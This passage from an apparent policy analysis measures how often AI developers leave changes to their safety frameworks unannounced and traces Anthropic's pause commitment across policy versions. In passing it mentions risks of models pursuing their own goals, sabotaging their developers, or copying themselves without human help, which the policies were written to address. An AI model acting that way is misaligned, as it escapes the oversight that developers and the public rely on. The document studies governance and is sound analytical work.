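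Grades also can't reveal cuts in areas where a company already scores zero, because the score can't go lower. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, so any of them could cut a vague remark about audits without affecting its grade. A grader may also miss changes on subjects outside the criteria, and changes too small to move a score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. With scores this low, removing one illustrative figure may not change a company's grade.

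Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks and also listed individual changes for the two companies that revised theirs during the study, including Google DeepMind's loss of the doubling. They warned that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. The two methods work best together, with tracing used to find the changes and a rubric to help judge which of them matter.

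### How reliable the codes are

A model from Anthropic's Claude family proposed codes for all 710 rows in Zhu's dataset, each of which follows one commitment across one revision. A check confirmed that the quotations in the rows matched the documents, which rules out invented text but not misjudged codes. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, including every material change for which the model had reported low confidence. Zhu spot-checked 45 of the other 466, changed one, and accepted the rest.

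To see whether the results would repeat, Zhu had the same model code all 710 rows three more times without access to any earlier codes. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If two coders would disagree on 40 of 100 rows by chance but disagree on only 4, alpha is 0.9. The three runs scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on whether a change was material, and 0.90 or 0.91 on which of the six outcomes applied. Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Agreement was lower on whether the company had announced a change, which is a separate judgment.

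On 249 rows, at least one run disagreed with an existing code. Zhu reexamined all of them, then had new copies of the model code the same rows without seeing any earlier answers. These blind coders matched the revised codes on materiality in 93% of rows and on outcome in 83%. The alpha for materiality was only 0.43 because nearly all the disputed rows were material. Two coders who assigned that label at random, but as often as the actual coders did, would disagree on only about 12 or 13 rows in a hundred. The actual coders disagreed on 7, which is only somewhat better than chance. The 93% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the coders could recognize the few immaterial changes in this group.

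After these two steps, Zhu had changed 19 materiality codes and 43 outcome codes. Some of these were in the group that had passed the spot check, so the check's result of one error in 45 had slightly understated the error rate. The main result, the share of changes that were weakenings, removals or relocations, fell only from 77% to 75%.

As a third check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on materiality, and both scored 0.92 on outcome. Their loosening shares were 78% and 77%, compared with 85% for Zhu's codes on the same sample. A different coder would probably find slightly less loosening, but the same overall direction.

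These checks do not test the first step of the method. All three reruns started from the original list of commitments, so any promise missing from that list was missing from the reruns too. The written rules are also not fully independent of the data, because Zhu settled six questions about the rules only after those questions came up in the first pass.

The largest weakness, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other human coded any of the material. Models from the same family may misread the text in the same ways, so high agreement between them doesn't establish that their codes are correct. Anthropic, which made the models, is also one of the companies under study. The person who settled the disputes had written the codebook and had a hypothesis about the outcome. Zhu has published the 50-row sample with its instructions, so other people can now code it and compare their answers. Until someone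 does, a reader who wants to rely on a particular code should check that row against the two versions.

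## Measuring how much of a revision was announced

A coder can check each material change against the developer's account of the revision. Zhu counts a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise, the change is silent.

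Microsoft's 2026 changelog contains a clear example of a partial announcement. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations." A reader can tell from this that the schedule changed, but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent.

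A single line about a group of commitments counts as announcing the change to each of them if it gives the direction of the change and is specific enough for a reader to find the commitments.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has two forms, because partial announcements could reasonably go on either side:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

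lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The difference between the strict and lenient rates is the share of changes that were partially announced. The strict rate suits readers who rely on the changelog alone, while the lenient rate suits those who will open both versions once something points them to the right passage.

The lenient rate can be too generous. Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, and Zhu counts this as a partial announcement of the change that removed the doubling from its research threshold. The change therefore doesn't count as silent under the lenient rate, even though most readers would have guessed the opposite of what happened.

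### OpenAI's 2025 revision as an example

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a beta version from December 2023. The new version has a twelve-item changelog in an appendix, and OpenAI also published an announcement. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 30 weakened or removed commitments, 2 strengthened them and 10 added new ones.

The account announced 18 of the 42 changes, such as a new freedom to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. It partially announced 14. The other 10 were silent, including a footnote that ordinarily exempts certain modified models from extra safety measures. The two rates are therefore:

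strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 24 ÷ 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 24%

These figures are uncertain because they are based on only 42 cases. The 95% confidence intervals run from 42% to 71% for the strict rate and from 13% to 39% for the lenient one.

The blogger thezvi had reached a similar conclusion about the changelog without calculating anything, warning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." OpenAI's announcement did not supply the missing changes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the update as bringing "a sharper focus", "stronger requirements" and "clearer operational guidance". Someone who read only that introduction would not expect 30 losses and 2 strengthenings among the existing commitments.

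### Results for eight revisions

Zhu calculated the rates for eight revisions by six developers. The revisions contain 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%.

| Revision | Type of account | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate (95% interval) | Lenient rate |
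|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% (45–66) | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% (57–76) | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemized | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% (42–71) | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% (58–87) | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% (31–66) | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% (56–76) | 42% |
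| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemized | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% (65–95) | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% (51–85) | 25% |
| All eight | | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% (59–69) | 30% |

Three large revisions, two by Anthropic and one by Meta, account for 63% of the changes. They don't distort the total much, since a simple average of the eight strict rates is 66%. The ranking of companies is less reliable. Microsoft has the highest rates, but they are based on only 21 changes, and its intervals overlap with most of the others. Meta made many more silent changes than Microsoft. Naver's figures include some changes wrongly counted as additions, because its first framework is available in English only as a summary.

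The interval for the total is probably too narrow. Its formula treats the 392 changes as independent, but all the changes in one revision share a changelog and probably the same writers. A company that decides to write a short changelog leaves dozens of changes unexplained at once. The study effectively has eight observations of how companies describe revisions, including two from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind.

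xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu treats the rate as undefined in such cases, since there is no account to check. This is a reasonable definition, but it means that a company can stay out of the total by publishing nothing. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

### Counting by section

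The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Zhu recalculated them after grouping the changes by framework section, which gave 170 groups. A group counted as announced if the account announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The rate falls when counted by section because a section counts as announced if the changelog announces any of its changes. For example, if the changelog announces one of five changes in a section, four changes are silent when counted by commitment, but the whole section counts as announced. If a section instead counts as silent when more than half of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58%.

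A hospital that relies on one particular promise needs the rate by commitment, which shows how likely the changelog is to reveal a change to that promise. A journalist deciding which parts of a new framework to read closely may care more about the rate by section, but even by that measure the changelog clearly announces a change in only about half of the sections that changed.

On the strict reading, the share of silent changes also varied by subject, from 46% for what a company will test to 78% for governance. Zhu did not test these differences and draws no conclusion from them. Some categories are very small, such as third-party involvement, which has only 17 changes with an account.

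### Does the type of account matter?

The corpus contains 19 revisions between labeled versions, and the developers accounted for them in four ways:

- **Redline:** a marked-up copy. Anthropic published one for five revisions.
- **Itemized:** a changelog that lists individual changes. There are six.
- **Narrative:** prose that describes the revision, usually an announcement post. There are four.
- **None:** no account at all, as in xAI's four revisions.

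Lists appear to reveal more than essays, as one might expect. The strict rate is 61% for the five itemized revisions in the table and 70% for the three narrative ones. The lenient rates are much closer, at 29% and 32%.

To check whether the strict gap could be due to chance, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labeling three of the eight revisions as narrative. Of these, 13% produce a gap at least as large as the real one, so the data don't establish a difference. A sample this small could hardly have established one, because the real gap would have to be among the two largest of the 56 to fall below the usual 5% cutoff. The companies also chose their own formats. If they tend to write essays about sweeping revisions and lists about modest ones, the size of the revision could explain the gap.

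Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in the account. Revisions with more items tend to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order. The correlation with the number of words is weaker, at −0.24. Neither passes the conventional significance test, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.74 in either direction for eight revisions. The correlation for items shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes, to allow for bigger revisions needing longer lists. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each listed six items in 2026, but their strict rates were 48% and 86%.

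Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy illustrates that length alone doesn't help. It ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly announce 58 of 86 changes. It did not mention, for instance, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues cite the same revision as evidence that companies can be more open about changes, because Anthropic published "extensive public reasoning" for giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. Both assessments are fair, since Anthropic explained its most important change at length but did not list the others.

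### What one redline shows

A redline marks every change, so a redlined revision has a silent revision rate of zero by definition. To test this, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of the 61 commitments, Anthropic kept 56 without a material change, weakened four and added one. The redline marked all five changes.

Anthropic had also published a version-history entry and a changelog. On the strict reading, a reader with only those two texts would have missed two of the five changes. In the changelog, Anthropic mentioned how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not how this had changed. Neither text included the change to the comparison that determines when an internal model falls within the scope of a risk report.

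This is useful evidence that a redline can reveal what a company's own summary leaves out, but it comes from a single small revision with five changes. A redline works well when most of the old text survives, because each marked passage stands out. When a company rewrites the whole document, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, a redline may show little more than the old text crossed out and the new text inserted, and the reader would still have to match old commitments to new ones by hand.

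Giving every redline a score of zero is also somewhat circular. For other accounts, Zhu asks whether a reader would learn the direction of the change. A redline guarantees only that the reader can see the old and new wording. No text from Anthropic stated the direction of the two changes that its summaries missed, so a reader of the redline had to work it out by comparing the wording.

### Losses and gains

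The silent revision rate includes improvements, so it doesn't directly measure how many promises companies quietly dropped. Of the 252 changes that were silent on the strict reading, 130 were losses, meaning that the company weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Another 28 strengthened a commitment, and 94 added one. Most of the silent changes behind Meta's 67% rate were new commitments.

Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, including xAI's, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments were losses, or 75% (interval 70% to 80%). This result doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out each developer in turn gives shares between 67% and 78%. The companies also added 173 commitments, and when these are included, losses make up 48% of all material changes.

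Other researchers have also found that companies weakened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues listed cases at xAI and Google DeepMind, though Zhu used some of their examples to calibrate the coding, so the two studies are not fully independent. Seven experts graded companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, but also that several companies had published fuller frameworks. Neither source measured how much of their revisions the companies announced.

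Zhu's most striking claim is that losses are silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict reading. These are the counts for each revision:

| Revision | Losses not clearly announced | Strengthenings not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
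| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 130 of 187 | 28 of 54 |

According to Zhu's test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if losses and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent. But the test treats every change as independent, and Zhu rejects it as too optimistic when comparing types of account. The same objection applies here. Losses were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, which is suggestive, but eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time.

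The result also depends heavily on Google DeepMind's two revisions, which clearly announced 11 of 17 strengthenings but none of 23 losses. For the other five companies, the rates are 65% for losses and 59% for strengthenings, a gap of six points instead of eighteen. There is strong evidence that Google DeepMind described its improvements more clearly than its losses, but much weaker evidence that AI developers in general do so.

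On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears even with Google DeepMind included. Companies left 33% of losses and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they stated what had happened for 48% of strengthenings and only 30% of losses. If the asymmetry is real, it is in how companies describe their changes, with losses more often appearing under a neutral or flattering heading.

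### Before and after January 2026

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks. Zhu compared revisions before and after that date. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%.

At most, this comparison shows no obvious general improvement in the months after the law took effect. It can't show that the law failed, let alone that it made companies less open. The earlier group consists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the later group has no OpenAI revision and includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver. For the two companies in both groups, the strict rate moved in opposite directions, rising from 56% to 67% at Anthropic and falling from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind.

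### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Vaughan argued that when an organization divides its work among specialists, no one in it can see how far the whole has departed from its own rules, even if nobody is hiding anything.

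A safety framework could go through the same process. A security team edits one part, the people who run the tests edit another, and someone else writes the changelog from what they know about the project. That person describes the main themes but misses many of the sentences that changed under each. This would explain why about a third of all changes were partially announced. It would also explain scattered omissions from the changelog, but it gives no particular reason for losses to be omitted more often than gains.

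The other explanation, decoupling, comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 work and Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). They described organizations that show outsiders a respectable formal structure while keeping it separate from what they actually do. Decoupling predicts that such an organization will advertise new safeguards and say little about the ones it loosens.

Zhu concludes that the partial announcements fit structural secrecy and the difference between losses and gains fits decoupling. The second conclusion depends on a difference that is hard to establish outside Google DeepMind. Even if the difference is general, structural secrecy could also explain it. A new safeguard usually has a team that worked on it and wants it mentioned, while someone may weaken a promise by accident when shortening a paragraph. Changelog writers would then hear about more of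 the gains than the losses, even if nobody was trying to make the company look good. Zhu makes the related point that the writers may simply champion the new measures.

The corpus also can't fully test decoupling, which concerns the gap between what an organization displays and what it does, because the corpus contains only documents and no evidence of the companies' conduct. Companies did announce some of the most damaging changes. Meta listed its decision to permit releases at the high-risk threshold, and Anthropic explained the end of its unilateral promise to pause, although it had softened an earlier form of that promise in 2024, a change Zhu codes as silent. These announcements don't refute decoupling either, because a company trying to protect its image might still announce changes that outsiders are certain to notice. Drafts and internal correspondence would help settle the question,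 particularly if they showed whether the changelog's writers had a complete list of changes and chose which ones to include.

### How far to trust the figures

Deciding whether a change was announced is harder than deciding whether it was material, and the coders agreed on it less often. On the changes where all three answers were possible, Zhu's three repeat runs agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.76 to 0.80, but with the final codes at only 0.70 or 0.71. Two other Claude models coded 33 such changes and scored 0.59 and 0.60 against the final codes, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

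Nearly all of these models' disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. That boundary affects the strict rate, and it accounts for the entire apparent difference between losses and gains. On the full sample, the two models would have given strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's codes. Another team might therefore get a strict rate several points below 64%, though probably still above half.

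The lenient rate is more troubling, because it fell from 53% to 30% over the last rounds of checking. The repeat runs had coded changes as partially announced much more often than Zhu had, and after rereading the disputed rows Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because these moves don't affect it. The final lenient codes are probably better, since the two outside models' codes matched them on 94% of the sample. Still, the lenient rate should be quoted with caution, because it fell by almost half when Zhu applied the rules more carefully.

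Of the first 56 corrections to the model's codes, 46 moved changes from silent to partially announced, which left the strict rate unchanged, and eight moved changes from announced to partially announced, which raised it. These counts contradict Zhu's argument that the first corrections ran against the strict result. Corrections in that direction would have been reassuring, because Zhu settled the disputes and expected to find silence. The later corrections did lower the strict rate slightly.

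The results show no obvious favoritism toward Anthropic, whose models did the rest of the coding. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, compared with 66% for the other companies, and leaving Anthropic out makes the overall share of losses smaller. But these comparisons can't rule out bias, because nobody knows what the rates would be under independent coding. The paper also reports three revisions on each side of the comparison around January 2026, when there are three on one side and five on the other, and it counts seven Anthropic revisions but lists eight.

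Another limit is that Zhu did not trace two revisions that had a changelog or announcement, Anthropic's 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's 1.0 to 2.0. Adding them would give ten observations instead of eight and show whether Google DeepMind's pattern goes back to its first revision.

Zhu also has no comparison group, such as the safety rules of another industry, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Companies in every field may leave out most of the detail when they summarize a long document. In that case the rate would still be a reason not to rely on the summary, but it would be weak evidence about AI developers in particular.

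No developer appears to have published a reply to the study, and no other team appears to have repeated it. A replication could start with the changes that Zhu coded as announced or partially announced. If human coders separated those two categories differently for losses than for strengthenings, the eighteen-point gap could shrink or disappear, even if they agreed with every other code.

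## Anthropic's promise to pause, followed through every version

The silent revision rate gives every change the same weight, but readers care about some promises far more than others. The best-known promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Nine versions of the policy have taken effect, and people who have read them disagree about when this promise ended and whether it was ever binding.

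| Version | Effective date | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when it can't follow its safety procedures |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | To "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when required safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (summary) |
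| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The same summary, and "we will pause training" in one security case |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, with a note that Anthropic may consider pausing in other situations |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | 29 April and 26 May 2026 | No announced change to the pause |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The same, with a new definition of the models that can trigger a delay |

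### From "pause" to "act promptly"

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. According to the text that Zhu quotes, it committed to pausing scaling (training larger and more capable models) "and/or" delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. The "and/or" arguably allowed Anthropic to delay a release while it continued training. But the clause applied at every level and set a definite consequence for missing safeguards.

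Version 2.0 has a softer consequence. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately, the company would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave "the same level of assurance". Zhu codes this as a silent weakening.

In the changelog entry for version 2.0, which also appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic mentioned the promise only to reassure readers. It described the new version as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It did not tell readers that missing safeguards no longer led straight to a pause. Anthropic could still defend the description, because the interim measures had to be as safe as the ones they replaced.

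In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund date the end of the pause commitment to February 2026, sixteen months later. They rely on the policy's description of itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund infer from this that Anthropic would pause if it believed the risks were too high.

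Version 2.2 also contains one explicit promise to pause. Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, it would not train another model that was equally or more capable. It would check the new model's abilities during training, and if they reached the first model's level, it would "pause training" until the security was in place. Neither the 2.1 nor the 2.2 changelog lists this clause as an addition, so it probably dates from version 2.0.

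The two readings are therefore compatible. Anthropic kept the general principle until February 2026, but from October 2024 it had a way to continue without the required safeguards, and the explicit pause applied to only one case. Zhu matched the original promise to the passage on interim measures. A coder who matched it to the clause on training would also have recorded a weakening, but would have described the pause as narrowed rather than lost.

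### The escape clause

Anthropic had always reserved an exception for dangerous rivals. Williams and Freund recount that under version 1.0, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example they cite from the text is a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defense.

The second version of the clause covered much more ordinary circumstances. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. The other developer didn't have to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be near. Anthropic said that if it did lower them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

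This change matters because competition between developers is more common than an extreme emergency. A company that expects rivals to build comparable models with weaker protections can expect to qualify for the second exception. The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't mention this change, though it describes eleven others in some detail.

### What Anthropic announced in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic loosened several other commitments in version 2.0 and openly listed many of these changes. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help went from being a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. Anthropic also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin before a model reached a dangerous level. It extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, or until a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure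 of the computing power and efficiency behind a model.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had fallen short of some of these rules. According to its policy page, one round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company considered the risk minimal and changed both rules. The disclosure lets readers see which failures came before which revisions, even if they may think Anthropic should have kept the rules and tried harder to follow them.

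Two edits in 2025 drew particular criticism. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so tests for level 4 would be ready when it developed level 3 models. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

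Anthropic stated plainly in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to maintain the old promise. The summary on its policy page mentions only the new one, so someone who read only that page wouldn't have known that the old promise had been dropped. That promise would soon have mattered, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards two months later and acknowledged in its announcement of version 3.0 that ASL-4 and the levels above it were still largely undefined in February 2026.

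The other edit, in version 2.2, concerned theft by insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced the change openly, with a redline and its reasons. But the change loosened the requirement on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard later that month.

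### What replaced the pause in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

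The remaining commitments depend on what competitors do. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

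A second commitment covers the case where competitors with such models can all make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection. This can trigger a delay even when Anthropic has no lead, but only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

Both commitments apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, but couldn't speed up research this much, would not trigger either delay. Anthropic does commit to keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections for such a model, but Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to keep them.

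Version 3.0 also reverses what happens under uncertainty. Version 2.2 started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax only after concluding that a rival was passing a threshold. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals. This makes continuing, rather than waiting, the default when nobody knows what competitors are building. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

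### What else version 3.0 dropped or moved

The Anthropic announcement explains the general restructuring at length, but says much less about individual commitments.

| Commitment before 3.0 | What happened to it | What the announcement told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without adequate safeguards | Replaced by delays that depend on competitors | Unilateral commitments would become "more realistic" |
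| Future security against theft by governments | Now a recommendation to the industry | The highest safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone |
| An affirmative safety case for models that automate junior research | Now a recommended "strong argument", at a higher threshold | Only the general split between plans and recommendations |
| Full assessment after a set increase in compute or six months | Replaced by regular Risk Reports | The new schedule, but not the end of the compute trigger |
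| Deletion of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) in some security cases | Removed | Only the general move to more realistic commitments |
| Thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed | Nothing |
| A list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Removed | Nothing |
| Independent security audits | Relocated, in looser form, to a compliance document | Nothing |

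Zhu codes the dropping of the promise to pause as announced. That is fair if the policy's own introduction counts as part of the account, because it discusses what happens when one developer pauses and others don't. The announcement post alone is less clear, since it never uses the word "pause" and readers would have to infer the change from the phrase "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu also codes the dropping of the promise to delete model weights as announced, based on the same sentence. A stricter coder could reasonably call that change partially announced, since nothing in the post suggests that Anthropic had ever promised to delete anything.

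The affirmative case was a written explanation of how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The company had to produce one once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, and with it the requirement that Anthropic show it had dealt with the risk. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of what an affirmative case would have.

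The watch list may have mattered more than its obscure place in the policy suggests. Williams and Freund note that the old policy identified cyber operations as a capability under active assessment, and that version 3.0 drops the reference. They found no explanation for this change or for the removal of the radiological and nuclear categories, but they suggest Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

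### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that reasoning depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

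The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, model behavior, and public policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress openly. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but later became more positive, largely because of the reports and the roadmap. They also warned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Neither addition replaces a pause. Anthropic can tell the public in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and still release it.

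### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.1 clarified that it could. The current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even outside the listed situations. That wording is two rungs below a promise to pause on Zhu's ladder of obligation.

Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of version 3.1. On its policy page, it describes two minor updates and says neither significantly changed the substance. In the changelog, it lists three updates and acknowledges that the one about automated research "involves some substantive changes". That update concerned the definition of a highly capable model, so it affected when Anthropic might have to delay.

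Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get the trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. Version 3.3 lowered the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in one respect and raised it in another. Under version 3.0, the weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while comparable damage is now enough. But a model previously had only to help significantly, and it now has to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers can't tell from it whether the threshold went up or down.

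In version 3.4, Anthropic redefined highly capable models again. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in what Anthropic calls effective scale, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

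The threshold is demanding because progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools kept it steady, the tools would have doubled the speed of research, and the threshold would still not be met. Anthropic explained this in the changelog, which makes it a good example of an announced change. But Anthropic didn't mention there that the same definition controls the promise to delay.

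### The threshold and the delay in November 2026

The definition soon became important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later, on 9 November, Anthropic published its judgment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met that threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

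Both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about the direction of research. Together they suggest that Anthropic was at least close to meeting the first condition for a delay, which covers models it "will imminently develop". The other condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic itself judges whether it has that evidence, and an outsider would need to know a lot about several companies' unreleased models to check.

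On 30 November, Anthropic delayed a model's release anyway and limited employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CEO Dario Amodei said that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay might last beyond January. One of the dangers was hacking, which has no threshold of its own in the current policy.

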